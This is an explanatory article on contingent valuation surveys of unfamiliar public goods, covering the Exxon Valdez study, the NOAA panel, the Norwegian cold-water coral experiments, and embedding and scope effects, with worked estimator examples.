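# Contingent valuation of unfamiliar goods: embedding, scope insensitivity and protest answers

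## How surveys put a price on things that are never sold

Contingent valuation is a survey method for estimating the money value of things that no market sells. An interviewer describes a change, such as protecting a forest or preventing an oil spill, and asks what the respondent would pay for it, or how the respondent would vote if it cost the household a stated sum. The value is "contingent" because it holds only for the hypothetical market the interviewer has described. Economists use the results in cost-benefit analyses, and governments in the United States have used them to claim damages from polluters. Many of the goods are ones that most respondents had never bought, used or thought about before the interview. For these unfamiliar goods, the stated value often depends on what else is on offer and barely rises with quantity, and some people refuse to name a price.

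### Willingness to pay, and for what

Economists usually use such a survey to estimate willingness to pay (WTP), the most a person would give up to obtain the good. They can also estimate willingness to accept (WTA), the least a person would take as compensation for losing the good or forgoing it. The choice depends on whether the person already has a right to the good. WTA fits someone who has a right to a clean beach and could demand payment for its loss, while WTP fits someone who has no such right and would have to buy it.

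Economists long thought the choice between WTP and WTA mattered little, since in the standard theory the two differ only because owning the good makes a person slightly richer. But surveys between 1974 and 1980 produced WTA figures four to sixteen times as large as WTP, as Banzhaf (2016) recounts in *Constructing Markets*, a history of the method. Some economists replied that the theory, read properly, allows a large gap. Others thought that respondents found the idea of selling a public good absurd and used the question to express outrage, or that people value a thing more once they own it. Practitioners mostly stopped asking for WTA, even where they agreed it was the correct measure.

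The other distinction is between use value and passive-use value. When an oil spill kills fish, fishermen lose the market price of the catch, and motels lose income that can be read from their accounts. Swimmers and anglers also lose something, which economists can estimate from the trips people make and the distances they travel. All of these are losses of use value. Passive-use value, also called non-use or existence value, is the value that people place on a thing they never use or visit. The US government convened a panel to judge contingent valuation, and in its *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) observed that passive-use values leave no "behavioral trails" for an economist to follow. A person in Ohio may be glad that an Alaskan bay is unspoiled but do nothing about it. If that gladness is to count as a benefit, economists have to measure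 it by asking people.

Contingent valuation was first applied to a good that respondents knew. In 1947 the resource economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup suggested valuing public goods by survey, and Robert Davis carried out the first application for a Harvard dissertation in 1963. Davis asked visitors to the Maine woods whether they would still have made their trip if it had cost a given amount more, then raised the figure until they said no or lowered it until they said yes. In 1967 John Krutilla argued that people value some natural places merely for existing. Once economists accepted that as a benefit, surveys were the only way they had to measure it, and respondents no longer needed any acquaintance with the good they were valuing.

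### The Alaska questionnaire

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound and released 11 million gallons of crude oil. Few people used the area for recreation, so any losses to the public had to be mostly passive-use losses. Later that year a federal appeals court ruled in *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* that the public could recover such losses from polluters. It also struck down a rule that had ranked contingent valuation last among the permitted techniques.

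The State of Alaska, which was suing Exxon, hired a team led by the economist Richard Carson and the survey researcher Robert Mitchell. The team spent eighteen months on focus groups, trial interviews and four pilot surveys before sending interviewers to a random sample of American homes early in 1991. They completed 1,043 interviews, a response rate of 75 percent. The sample happened to include no Alaskan households, so the answers were almost purely passive-use values. *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 1992) gives the survey's full wording and is about the best example there is of the method carried out without a tight budget.

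The interview lasted about forty minutes, nearly half of it description. The interviewer first asked general questions about public issues, without revealing the topic, then showed maps and photographs of the Sound. The photographs included living birds and otters but no oiled ones, because the team wanted any error to make the estimate too low. Respondents were told that searchers had found 22,600 dead birds, that the true toll was between 75,000 and 150,000, and that about 580 otters and 100 seals had died. They were also told that no bird species faced extinction and that bird populations would recover within three to five years.

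The interviewer then described what respondents could pay for, a program to prevent another spill. Carson and Mitchell's team did not ask about compensation for the first spill because, although they accepted that willingness to accept (WTA) was the right measure for damage already done to a public resource, they doubted that anyone could elicit it believably. The interviewer explained that scientists expected another spill with the same effects within ten years, before double-hulled tankers had replaced the old fleet. Two Coast Guard ships could escort every tanker through the Sound and, if one leaked, surround it with a floating barrier.

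The interviewer then described the payment vehicle, the way the money would be collected. The oil companies would pay a special tax, and each household would pay a single extra charge with its federal taxes. The team had also tried using higher oil prices, but Iraq's invasion of Kuwait had made petrol prices so unstable that people might have reacted to the news from the Gulf. Before the vote, the interviewer read out respectable reasons for opposing the programme, such as that it would protect no other part of the country and that the household might have better uses for the money.

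The team asked respondents whether they would vote for or against the programme if it cost their household a total of $10, $30, $60 or $120, with the amount assigned to each household at random. Those who voted for it then got a higher price, and those who voted against it or were unsure got a lower one.

The interviewers spent the rest of the interview asking respondents why they had voted as they did, how much damage they expected without the ships, and whether they thought the ships would work. People who had voted yes without much conviction could take their vote back, and ten did. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003), the journal version of the study, reports that roughly half the respondents had assumed the next spill would do more damage than the last one, or less, or none. About a third doubted that the ships would prevent most of the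 damage. Even after twenty minutes of maps, photographs and careful wording, many respondents were therefore valuing something other than the good described to them. As one would expect, people were willing to pay more if they expected worse damage and less if they doubted the ships would work.

### Asking for a number or asking for a vote

Instead of asking respondents to vote, a survey can ask an open-ended question, such as "What is the most you would pay?" This format yields an exact figure from every respondent, and early practitioners often used it. Arrow and colleagues gave two reasons against it. People almost never have to put a dollar figure on a public good, so their answers are likely to vary with trivial details of the scenario. And a respondent who takes the question seriously may notice that they can make a point by naming a huge figure without having to pay it. Davis's bidding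 game gives respondents an amount to react to, but later work found that their final figures drifted towards the interviewer's starting amount.

In the referendum format, respondents vote yes or no on a policy at one stated cost, which the researcher varies across respondents. Voters already know this task from school bonds and ballot measures. The format also removes the obvious motive to lie. If the government can compel payment once the policy passes, respondents do best by voting yes when they think the policy is worth more than it costs and no when they think it is worth less. This holds only if respondents believe their answers might affect the decision, a condition economists call consequentiality.

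A single yes-or-no question reveals little about how much a household values a programme, since a yes at $30 shows only that the programme is worth at least $30 to that household. Follow-up prices like those in the Alaska survey narrow the range, but they introduce a bias. Someone who has just agreed to $30 and is then asked about $60 may suspect that the government will waste the difference, and vote no for that reason. *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) describes a consensus that the single yes-or-no question is the "gold standard", but most of the paper deals with problems in the data it produces.

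### From votes to a value

Suppose researchers have put different costs to different groups and recorded the share voting yes in each. The commonest way to get a value out of this is to fit a logit curve:

Pr(yes) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − bA)))

Here A is the cost, and a and b are numbers chosen so that the curve fits the votes as closely as possible. The larger b is, the faster support falls as the cost rises. When A equals a/b, the inner bracket is zero, exp(0) is 1, and the probability of a yes is one half. So the median WTP is a/b, the cost at which the vote would tie.

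Whitehead and colleagues illustrate this with an exercise from a textbook, in which a government would buy poor farmland and let it return to wetland for migratory birds. The exercise uses ten costs, from $5 to $50, with 100 respondents at each. The share willing to pay falls from 91 percent at $5 to 2 percent at $50. The fitted curve has a = 2.80 and b = 0.14, so the median willingness to pay is 2.80/0.14, or $20. The curve fits the data well, giving about 89 percent at $5 and between 1 and 2 percent at $50.

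The Turnbull estimator does without a curve. It credits each respondent with the lowest WTP that the votes allow. If 60 percent would pay $10 and 45 percent would pay $15, then 15 percent of people have a WTP somewhere between those figures, and the estimator counts all of them at $10. In symbols, with costs A₁, A₂ and so on in rising order,

lower bound on mean WTP = Σ Aⱼ × (Pr(yes at Aⱼ) − Pr(yes at Aⱼ₊₁)),

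where the last term treats support as zero at any cost above the highest one in the survey. For the wetland the answer is $18. Whitehead and colleagues tried six estimators on these data, and all six landed between $18 and $21, with no statistically significant difference among them.

Real surveys rarely produce such clean results. In 120 data sets from 51 published articles, the same researchers found that support did not fall as the cost rose in 22 percent of comparisons between cost levels. Towards the top of the price range, an average of 23 percent of respondents still said yes. The second finding is the bigger problem, because the estimate of mean willingness to pay then depends on how much those people would have paid at prices they were never asked about.

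The Alaska survey had this problem in a mild form. On the first question, 67 percent voted yes at $10, 52 percent at $30, 51 percent at $60 and 34 percent at $120. Carson and colleagues counted "not sure" as a no and combined both rounds of votes into the following distribution. The Turnbull bound can be calculated from it with a few multiplications.

| Household's WTP lies between | Share of households | Counted as | Contribution to the mean |
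|---|---|---|---|
| $0 and $5 | 28.6% | $0 | $0.00 |
| $5 and $10 | 2.9% | $5 | $0.15 |
| $10 and $30 | 15.0% | $10 | $1.50 |
| $30 and $60 | 15.7% | $30 | $4.71 |
| $60 and $120 | 15.7% | $60 | $9.42 |
| $120 and $250 | 13.2% | $120 | $15.84 |
| over $250 | 8.8% | $250 | $22.00 |

The last column adds up to about $53.60. Two-fifths of that comes from the 9 percent of households in the bottom row, even though the estimator counts each of them at only $250. A smooth curve fitted to the same votes gave a mean of $97, and a variant that allowed for a cluster of people at exactly zero gave $79. The median stayed at about $30 across these methods.

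That is why the 1992 report used the median, which came to $31 at the time. Multiplied by the roughly 91 million English-speaking households in the country, it gave $2.8 billion. This is an odd way to estimate the total loss, because a total is the mean times the number of households, and the median shows only what price a majority would have accepted. The team defended the figure as a solid lower bound. Using the Turnbull bound instead of the median gives $4.87 billion, and using the $79 mean gives $7.19 billion.

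### Exxon's critics and the NOAA panel

No court tested the estimate, because Exxon settled with the state and federal governments in 1991 for $1 billion in damages and restitution. The company had also spent more than $2 billion on the response and clean-up. But Congress had passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal agency responsible for the coasts, to write rules for assessing the damage from future spills. Every company that shipped oil had a stake in whether those rules would allow contingent valuation.

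A defendant in such a case would normally hire experts to produce a lower number. According to Banzhaf, Exxon instead paid for research intended to show that the method could not produce a valid number for passive use at all. The economists and psychologists it funded presented their work in Washington in April 1992. One of their surveys found that people would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. A defender of the method, writing in the magazine Choices (1993), pointed out that the release coincided with heavy oil industry lobbying of the White House and the Cabinet. The dispute was bitter, and both sides paid for research, since Alaska had financed the study that Exxon's researchers were attacking. *Fraught with Controversy* (Maas and Svorenčík, 2017) examines the consulting behind the case, a kind of work that litigation mostly keeps hidden. An experiment's funding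 is a reason to examine its design closely, and researchers have done so at length for the bird survey and similar studies.

NOAA's general counsel responded by appointing a panel of outsiders, chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. The other members were three economists and a survey researcher, Howard Schuman. Three members had some earlier involvement in the dispute, since Solow and Schuman had advised the Alaska team and Arrow had been a commentator at Exxon's conference.

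In their January 1993 report, Arrow and colleagues took most of the criticisms seriously and called several "particularly compelling". They accepted that hypothetical questions tend to overstate what people would really pay, but rejected the claim that the answers contain no useful information. They concluded that a well-conducted study could give a court a reliable starting point for assessing damages, though not the final amount. They judged the method by a modest standard, comparing it with market research on new products and with other kinds of damages that courts already allow. Supporters nonetheless read the report as an endorsement, and the method spread. According to the OECD's *Contingent valuation method*, a chapter of its handbook on cost-benefit analysis, a bibliography published in 2011 had over 7,500 entries from more than 130 countries. The economist Jerry Hausman, who had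 written for Exxon's conference, was still calling the method hopeless in 2012.

The panel attached conditions to its endorsement. It wanted probability samples, in-person interviews, a referendum question, and WTP instead of WTA because WTP gives the lower figure. It said interviewers should forcefully remind respondents, just before the vote, of similar resources that remain undamaged, and should also stress that money spent on this programme can't be spent on other things. When researchers were unsure which design to use, they should choose the one that lowers the estimate. The Alaska study already met most of these conditions, but the panel faulted it for not testing the effect of its photographs and for not checking well enough whether respondents believed the information they were given about recovery.

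The condition that later caused the most argument was that the values people give must respond to the size of the harm. The panel put the burden of proof on the survey's designers and listed defects that would lead it to judge the findings "unreliable", including "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult". A study that found the same value for a large spill and a small one would fail. The panel also ruled out trying to pass this test by asking each respondent about several sizes in turn, since it thought people would then give different values merely because the questions invited them to. It did not define "inadequate" or specify how much more a larger harm should be worth.

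The panel compared valuing goods that people have never considered to forecasting demand for a product that does not yet exist. Market researchers had found that surveys are better at showing which of two things people prefer than how much they would pay for either. The panel therefore urged the government to establish agreed values for a few reference spills, so that later respondents could say whether preventing a new spill was worth more or less than preventing a known one.

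The panel also wanted every valuation question to offer a "no answer" option beside yes and no. It recommended that interviewers ask people who chose this option to explain why, without steering them, and that analysts separate those who were nearly indifferent, those who needed more time or information, those who wanted the decision made in some other way, and those who were bored. The panel had evidence that offering such an option changes results. In national surveys, close to a quarter of people will choose "don't know" on most attitude questions when interviewers offer it but give a substantive answer when they don't. The panel added that many people answer survey questions without apparent difficulty even when they do not understand them well.

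## What people answer when they have never thought about the good

People tend to answer questions about unfamiliar goods without much understanding, but a good can be unfamiliar in at least four ways, which need different remedies. A person may never have heard of it. They may have heard of it but never used it, as most people know of the Great Barrier Reef but have never swum there. They may use it but never have paid for it, as with the air in a smoggy city. Or they may know it well but never have weighed it against anything else, like an angler who knows a trout stream but has never compared the value of its fish with that of a repaired road or a month's groceries.

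An interviewer can teach respondents the basic facts about an unfamiliar good in half an hour. A good description may also partly substitute for experience of using the good, though how much is open to dispute. But a description can't give respondents practice at paying for it, and practice seems to matter. The economist John List found that experienced traders of sports memorabilia were less prone than novices to the endowment effect, the habit of valuing a thing more once one owns it, as Sandorf, Campbell and Hanley (2017) recount in *Disentangling the Influence of Knowledge on Attribute Non-Attendance*. Nobody gets comparable practice with a distant reef. Respondents also have to weigh for themselves, during the interview, what the good is worth to them.

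### Corals that almost nobody had heard of

A series of surveys about cold-water corals provides the best example of people valuing a good they have never thought about. The corals grow a few millimetres a year in dark water, mostly 200 to 400 metres down, and the largest known concentration is off Norway. According to Hakai Magazine's *Valuing the Unknown*, fewer than 5 percent of Norwegians had heard of them. Divers do not normally go that deep, so hardly anyone has used the coral in any way, and nobody has been asked to pay for it. Bottom trawling can crush a reef that took thousands of years to grow. The Norwegian government had protected 2,445 square kilometres and was considering protecting more.

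In the spring of 2013 a team of economists held 24 workshops across Norway, each with 12 to 23 people, and got usable answers from 397. The same moderator gave the same 25-minute talk at each one, explaining what the corals are, where they grow, what threatens them, how the state protects them, and the downsides of further protection, such as fishermen having to find other grounds and oil companies having to reroute pipelines. Participants could ask questions, then took an eight-question quiz that began with whether a coral is an animal, a plant or a fungus. The average score was 6.5, and 28.5 percent got everything right. That is a good result for people who had mostly never heard of the subject an hour earlier, though the quiz came straight after the talk and tested only facts about the ecosystem.

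The team then ran a choice experiment, a method closely related to contingent valuation in which respondents choose among packages that differ in several features, including cost. Each person completed twelve cards. A typical card had three options: 5,000 square kilometres of protected coral that was unimportant to fish and attractive to both industries, for 100 kroner a year in extra household tax; 10,000 square kilometres that was important to fish and attractive to neither industry, for 1,000 kroner a year; or no change, at no extra cost.

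Aanesen, Armstrong and colleagues (2015), in *Willingness to pay for unfamiliar public goods*, put the average WTP for more protection at €274 to €287, a large sum for something people had just learned about. The highest price on any card was 1,000 kroner, or roughly €120, less than half that average. The average therefore depends on the statistical model's extrapolation to prices that nobody was offered. The top of the Alaska distribution had the same problem.

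A choice experiment never asks for a total. The analyst assumes that each package has a score,

U = β₁ × size + β₂ × industry + β₃ × habitat + β₄ × cost + a random term,

and that people tend to pick the package with the highest score. The β's are weights chosen to fit the choices. WTP for one feature is its weight divided by the weight on cost, with the sign reversed, so for fish habitat it is −β₃/β₄. If many respondents pay no attention to the cost, β₄ comes out close to zero and the ratio explodes.

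Sandorf and colleagues used the coral data to show how much WTP estimates can depend on whether the model allows for people ignoring some features. They first fitted a model in which everyone considers every feature, though to differing degrees. The mean WTP for protecting fish habitat was about 75,000 kroner and the median about 15,000. They then used the model to sort people by which of the four features they had ignored, with sixteen possible combinations. The estimated chance that a person had ignored the cost averaged 44 percent, and the mean WTP for habitat fell to 164 kroner and the median to 8. Yet only 12 percent of participants had said afterwards that cost was unimportant to their choices.

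Someone who ignores the cost gives no information about how they would trade coral against money, and the researchers treat that person's WTP as undefined. The 164 kroner estimate is therefore not the true value that the other model missed. The exercise does show that many people did not weigh the coral against their own money, as the cards required, even though the talk had informed them about the coral.

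### Fish as the reason

The possibility that the reefs shelter fish explained more of people's willingness to pay than anything else on the cards. Aanesen's team could not tell whether participants were thinking of fish to eat or fish for their own sake, so some of the team investigated this in a later study, *Willingness to pay to protect cold-water coral* (Armstrong, Aanesen and colleagues, 2019). It combined new workshops in Norway and Ireland with a Norwegian internet survey, 546 people in all. On average, people would pay 341 kroner for the smaller increase in protected area, 424 for the larger, and 880 if the area was important habitat for fish. In the follow-up questions, the main motive, given by 63 percent, was the support that the coral gives to marine species regardless of human use.

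Willingness to pay for the larger area varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2,300 kroner, more than five times the mean. If the values follow a bell curve, some 43 percent of people would pay nothing for more protected coral as such, or would want compensation for it. For fish habitat the share is about 15 percent. Aanesen and Armstrong (2019), in *Trading Off Co-produced Marine Ecosystem Services*, analysed 75 internet respondents from northern Norway and found that a larger reserve made a package less attractive, while fish habitat made it more attractive by a slightly larger amount. The sample is small, but these people seem to have wanted the coral protected only if there were fish in it.

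Respondents had little besides the link to fish on which to base an answer. Hardly anyone has feelings about a coral they first heard of that afternoon, but most people already have some about fish, and the talk and the cards connected the two. Aanesen and Armstrong note that although fish do seem to gather at reefs, scientists had not verified that reefs in general are important for young fish. Much of the coral's measured value therefore depends on a biological claim that was still unverified when respondents said what they would pay.

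### The same talk on a screen

Workshops are expensive, and most surveys now reach people through the internet. Sandorf, Aanesen and Navrud (2016), in *Valuing unfamiliar and complex environmental goods*, replaced the moderator with videos that gave the same information and pictures, and put the coral questions to an internet panel. The two methods did equally well at drawing a sample, but the internet respondents gave significantly lower values, partly because many of them stuck with the free option of no change. People who rushed through the questionnaire or thought the survey would have no consequences were more likely to do this.

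The internet figures may be too low because people weren't paying attention. The workshop figures may also be too high, because a person who has given up an evening, listened to an enthusiast and asked questions may feel awkward about ticking "no change" twelve times. The comparison cannot separate these explanations. Lindhjem and Navrud (2011) reviewed such comparisons and found no clear evidence that internet answers are much worse, but warned that the studies often mix up the effect of the medium with differences in who responds.

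People who choose no change may still care about the good. Carlesi, Cubero Dudinskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating preferences for Mediterranean deep-sea ecosystem services*, asked 800 Italians online about donating to protect deep-sea corals and canyons. Of these respondents, 42 percent had never heard of the corals. Respondents chose no change over both options offered in 45 percent of cases. Just over half of these refusals were because of the cost, and only 4 percent were because the respondent thought protecting the deep sea was unimportant.

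### Listening to people decide

The coral researchers inferred what people had considered from their choices, whereas Schkade and Payne (1994), in *How People Respond to Contingent Valuation Questions*, asked people to think aloud while answering a WTP question about an environmental regulation. People seemed to construct their answers from a mix of considerations, including an obligation to pay a fair share of the solution's cost and a wish to signal concern about a larger set of environmental problems.

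People who work out a fair share or signal a wider concern are not reporting what the good is worth to them. Someone working out a fair share estimates the programme's total cost and divides it by the number of households, so they would name a smaller sum if they heard the programme was cheap, even though its benefit had not changed. Someone signalling wider concern includes a general worry in the amount they give for one regulation. Some psychologists have built a theory of these surveys on the idea that answers express attitudes. However, shoppers also think about what a thing ought to cost, and researchers don't discard sales data for that reason. Asking people to think aloud is also an imperfect method, since the reasons they can put into words may not be the ones that moved them.

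In "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?" (1991), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff contrasted two views of whether people already have the values that surveys try to elicit. Under what he called the philosophy of articulated values, people already have an answer to almost any question about what they want, and the interviewer only has to ask neutrally and record it. If the answer changes with the wording, the interviewer has asked badly. Under the philosophy of basic values, people have settled preferences only about familiar matters, and for everything else they must work out what their general values imply. Schwarz (1994), who studied how people understand survey questions, thought that much of the dispute over contingent valuation rested on the articulated-values view.

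Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012) take the second view in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*. They argue that people cannot know in advance what they want in every possible situation and so must construct specific preferences from more basic values. Lienhoop and MacMillan, in *Contingent Valuation*, say that people retrieve a preference for a familiar commodity but have to construct one for an unfamiliar one. Respondents seem to have constructed their coral answers this way, from a concern for fish and a talk about reefs.

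If this is right, no wording is neutral. An interviewer who says very little leaves respondents to take cues from whatever else is in the questionnaire, and one who helps a great deal may suggest the answer. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, accepted that some help was unavoidable and wanted analysts to give it openly, as architects building a defensible value with the respondent rather than archaeologists uncovering an existing one.

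### What experience and information change

If people build their values from what they know, knowing more should change those values. Trudy Cameron and Jeffrey Englin reported in 1997 that people with experience of fishing would pay significantly more for a doubling of trout numbers in the north-eastern United States. But people who like trout go fishing, so the high value may have led to the experience rather than the reverse. Storms provide a better test because they affect people regardless of their tastes. Fredrik Carlsson and Peter Martinsson found that Swedes who had lost power after a hurricane were more likely than others to state a positive WTP, but the amounts among those who did were no different. Sandorf, Campbell and Hanley's survey of the literature includes both studies, along with one about managing red grouse on British moorland, in which fuller and more positive information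 made people's choices more consistent but hardly changed what they would pay.

LaRiviere, Czajkowski and colleagues (2014) compared the effects of experience and knowledge in *Effects of Experience, Knowledge and Signals on Willingness to Pay*. For experience, they studied 558 visitors to beaches in Northern Ireland, who chose among beaches with different levels of wildlife, litter and risk of illness. For knowledge, they used the quiz scores from the coral workshops. In each group, they measured how much people would pay and how random their choices looked, meaning how often those choices departed from what the features of the packages would predict.

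Frequent beachgoers and high scorers on the quiz both chose less randomly than the rest and would pay more. People who visited the beach more often than average would pay £26.46 a visit for the best improvement on offer, compared with £12.82 for the others. High scorers would pay 3,121 kroner for the best coral package, and low scorers 1,109. LaRiviere and colleagues caution that this does not show cause and effect. Everyone at the workshops heard the same talk, and those who cared about the sea may have listened more closely.

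When Sandorf, Campbell and Hanley allowed for ignored features in the same coral data, high scorers had a slightly lower mean WTP than low scorers (144 kroner against 189 for fish habitat). High scorers were more likely to consider the habitat (about 100 percent against 75) and less likely to consider the cost (47 percent against 63). If a model assumes that everyone considers the cost, people who ignore it appear willing to pay more than they are. Because the sign of the relation between knowledge and WTP depends on the model, it is hard to conclude from these data that learning about coral makes people value it more.

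The workshops included one experiment. Before the choice cards, the organisers told a random half of the participants their quiz scores. This gave them no new information about coral, only about how much of the talk they had taken in. It made no systematic difference to what low scorers would pay. Among people with seven or eight right answers, those told their score would pay 776 kroner for the larger reserve, while the estimate for those not told was −263, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. For the smaller reserve the figures were 508 and −854. The published version, *The value of familiarity* (2014), gives the increase as $85 to $129. These are exactly the working paper's values for the informed high scorers converted to dollars, so the published increase appears to take the other group's value as zero.

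### Whether a value made on the spot is worth anything

An answer that someone makes up during the interview can still be informative if it rests on something stable, such as existing tastes. A diner in a foreign city may have no opinion about a dish until the waiter describes it. If she then orders it because she likes squid and can't stand chillies, we can learn a good deal about her tastes from the order, even though she decided on the spot. The order would be worthless as evidence if an irrelevant detail, such as the lighting, would have changed it.

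LaRiviere and colleagues suggest that the effect of the quiz scores could be sensible, even though a score is a fact about the respondent and not about the coral. People who are unsure whether they understood the talk are also unsure what the coral is worth to them, and a cautious person won't exchange money for something so uncertain. A score of eight out of eight removes some of that doubt, but a low score does not. The researchers also mention that people may enjoy feeling like connoisseurs, or feel a social responsibility once they know they are well informed. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

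There is better evidence that some of what people cared about was stable. People placed a positive value on fish habitat in Norway and in Ireland, in workshops and on the internet, before and after the fall in oil prices that hurt Norwegian incomes. The value they placed on the coral for its own sake was much less consistent, since participants in the Norwegian workshops would pay for it but the Irish would not. The agreement about fish is limited evidence, however, because all these surveys gave people much the same account of the coral, so they show only that different people respond similarly to one briefing. To find out whether the concern for fish would survive another briefing, researchers would have to assign people at random to different ones, such as one that emphasized the doubts about young fish and one that left them out. The grouse study comes closest to this test, and WTP barely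 changed in it.

The amounts are much less reliable. The choices of the same 397 people imply a mean of 164 kroner for fish habitat or 75,000, depending on what the analyst assumes about attention. The NOAA panel had noted that surveys rank things better than they price them. On the coral evidence, answers formed on the spot do show what people want, but they are close to worthless as a measure of how many kroner people would give for it. Some participants may still have been weighing the question after they handed in their cards. Aanesen told Hakai Magazine that participants later emailed her, some because they had become interested in protecting the corals and others to ask why they should put their money into it.

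The workshop participants were chosen to resemble Norwegians, but after half an hour they knew more about the coral than the people they represented. LaRiviere and colleagues note that this is desirable when a survey helps to design a ballot measure, because voters also inform themselves before they vote. A ministry doing a cost-benefit analysis holds no such vote and does not inform households first. Some people learn about the reefs anyway. Ankamah-Yeboah, Xuan and colleagues (2019) report in *Willingness to Pay for Conservation in the North Atlantic Deep-Sea Ecosystems* that in 2019, 59 percent of a highly educated Norwegian sample knew of the reefs off Lofoten and Vesterålen, and that people who had watched the BBC series Blue Planet II were more likely to know. But a household that has never heard of the coral will not notice whether it survives. The workshop figure is what that household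 might pay if it knew about the coral. Whether that amount counts as a benefit the household receives now depends on what makes people better off, which a more careful survey would not settle.

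## Embedding and the order in which goods are offered

The coral surveys asked people about only one good. The ministry that wants the answer is also considering parks, sewage works and flood defences, and how much a household says it will pay for coral may depend on whether the interviewer mentions these first. An embedding effect is a change in a good's stated value depending on whether people value it alone or as part of a larger package or sequence.

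The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch popularized the term "embedding" in *Valuing public goods* (1992), and researchers have since used it for at least three patterns. In the sequence effect, people value a good less when it is offered later. For example, they might pay less for clean air over the Grand Canyon after agreeing to pay for clean air at home. In scope insensitivity, people value a part about as highly as the whole, and might pay the same for one lake as for every lake in the region. In the third pattern, the values people give to the parts separately add up to more than the value they give to the package.

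Carson and Mitchell (1995), in *Sequencing and nesting in contingent valuation surveys*, complained that "embedding" was ill-defined and covered some effects that economic theory predicts and others that it does not. Kahneman and Knetsch later separated "regular" embedding, meaning the sequence effect, from "perfect" embedding, where the part is worth as much as the whole. Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, use "embedding" only when people value a good less after valuing a larger one, and have other names for the other effects. Most economists expect sequence effects but would be alarmed if people ignored quantity, so evidence for one should not count as evidence for the other.

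### Three goods, three samples

Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, describes a design that distinguishes the patterns. It uses a large good A, a smaller good B that is part of A, and a still smaller good C that is part of B. One sample values A, then B, then C. A second sample values B, then C, and a third values only C.

Kahneman and Knetsch surveyed people around Vancouver by telephone. Bishop (2018) describes each group's task in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation*. Group I valued a long list of environmental services that included wilderness, wildlife, parks, air pollution, water quality, industrial waste and disaster preparedness, then said how much of the total should go to disaster preparedness, and how much of that to rescue equipment and personnel. Group II began with disaster preparedness, and Group III valued only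 the rescue equipment and personnel. The table gives the mean answers, with medians in brackets.

| Good | Group I (66 people) | Group II (78 people) | Group III (74 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: environmental services | $135.91 ($50) | | |
| B: disaster preparedness | $29.06 ($10) | $151.60 ($50) | |
| C: rescue equipment and personnel | $14.12 ($1) | $74.65 ($16) | $122.64 ($25) |

Reading across a row tests for a sequence effect by comparing values for the same good at different points in a sequence. Reading down a column shows whether the same people give smaller goods smaller values. The diagonal, from $135.91 to $151.60 to $122.64, is the test of whether values respond to scope, because it compares people's answers for the first good they valued.

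The rows show a large sequence effect. Rescue equipment was worth almost nine times as much alone as at the end of Group I's sequence. The values along the diagonal are nearly equal, and Kahneman and Knetsch found no statistically significant difference between the medians. They concluded that the value such a survey assigns to a public good is "demonstrably arbitrary", and suggested that people were paying for moral satisfaction.

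Carson, who had led the Alaska study, reads the same table differently. Economic theory predicts the falls along the rows and down the columns, and the last step of the diagonal also goes in the right direction, with the median dropping from $50 to $25. Only the first step looks wrong, but Group II had heard a long description of what better disaster preparedness would involve, while Group I had heard a few words in a list and so had little reason to think that its list contained everything Group II was valuing. Carson, Flores and Meade (2000), in *Contingent Valuation: Controversies and Evidence*, add that the telephone interviews were short and vague about the goods, how they would be provided and the obligation to pay. The groups were also small, and a few large answers pulled the means far above the medians, so the survey could hardly have detected anything but a big difference along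 the diagonal.

How the survey asked its later questions also matters. Group I was dividing a sum it had already named, so the values in its column could only fall. On average it gave disaster preparedness 21 percent of the total, a generous share for one of seven items. Groups I and II both gave about 49 percent of the disaster money to rescue equipment, so people divided the last sum in much the same way wherever they had started. Rescue equipment ended up at $14 in one group and $75 in the other because both groups had begun with roughly the same total for goods of very different size. If Group I had named about $709 for the whole list, the same division would have put disaster preparedness at Group II's $152, and there would have been no sequence effect. Nickerson (1995), in *Does Willingness to Pay Reflect the Purchase of Moral Satisfaction?*, observes that the study contains two different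 embedding effects. The more striking one, along the rows, is largely a by-product of the flat diagonal.

### From $85 to 29 cents

Kemp and Maxwell (1993), in *Exploring a Budget Context for Contingent Valuation Estimates*, took the division much further in one of the studies Exxon sponsored. People who were asked only about reducing the risk of oil spills off Alaska valued the reduction at $85. Another group started with a broad range of government programmes, divided a total amount among them, and kept subdividing until they reached the same reduction in risk, which they valued at $0.29. That is about 1/300 of the value in isolation, as Baron (1997) notes in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*. Across the 91 million households in the Alaska estimate, the two values would come to $7.7 billion and $26 million.

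Repeated division alone can produce a figure as small as 29 cents, whatever people feel about Alaska. An item that receives a quarter of the money in each of four rounds ends up with 1/256 of the total. A critic of contingent valuation could reply, with some justification, that households pay for everything out of one income and that someone who hears about a single good forgets all the others. But nobody was proposing to buy the whole range of extra programmes at once. A household deciding on one new programme has to compare it with the things it already spends money on, and 29 cents is the programme's value to a household that is also buying all the others.

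### What consistent preferences would look like

Many economists replied that they would expect a good to lose value along a sequence even if everyone answered perfectly. Suppose a household would pay 30√n dollars to have n lakes cleaned. The value of each further lake is then

30 × (√n − √(n − 1)).

The household values the first lake at $30 and the next three at about $12, $10 and $8, which makes $60 for all four. Any particular lake is worth $30 if it comes first and $8 if it comes last, and a survey could correctly report either figure. If each lake is valued separately, the four values add up to $120, twice the value of the package. The household therefore shows a strong sequence effect and values the parts at more than the whole, though nothing is wrong with its preferences. It is still sensitive to scope, since it would pay twice as much for four lakes as for one.

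Values fall like this for two reasons. The lakes are substitutes, so a family with one clean lake to swim in has less use for another. The family also has less money left after each purchase.

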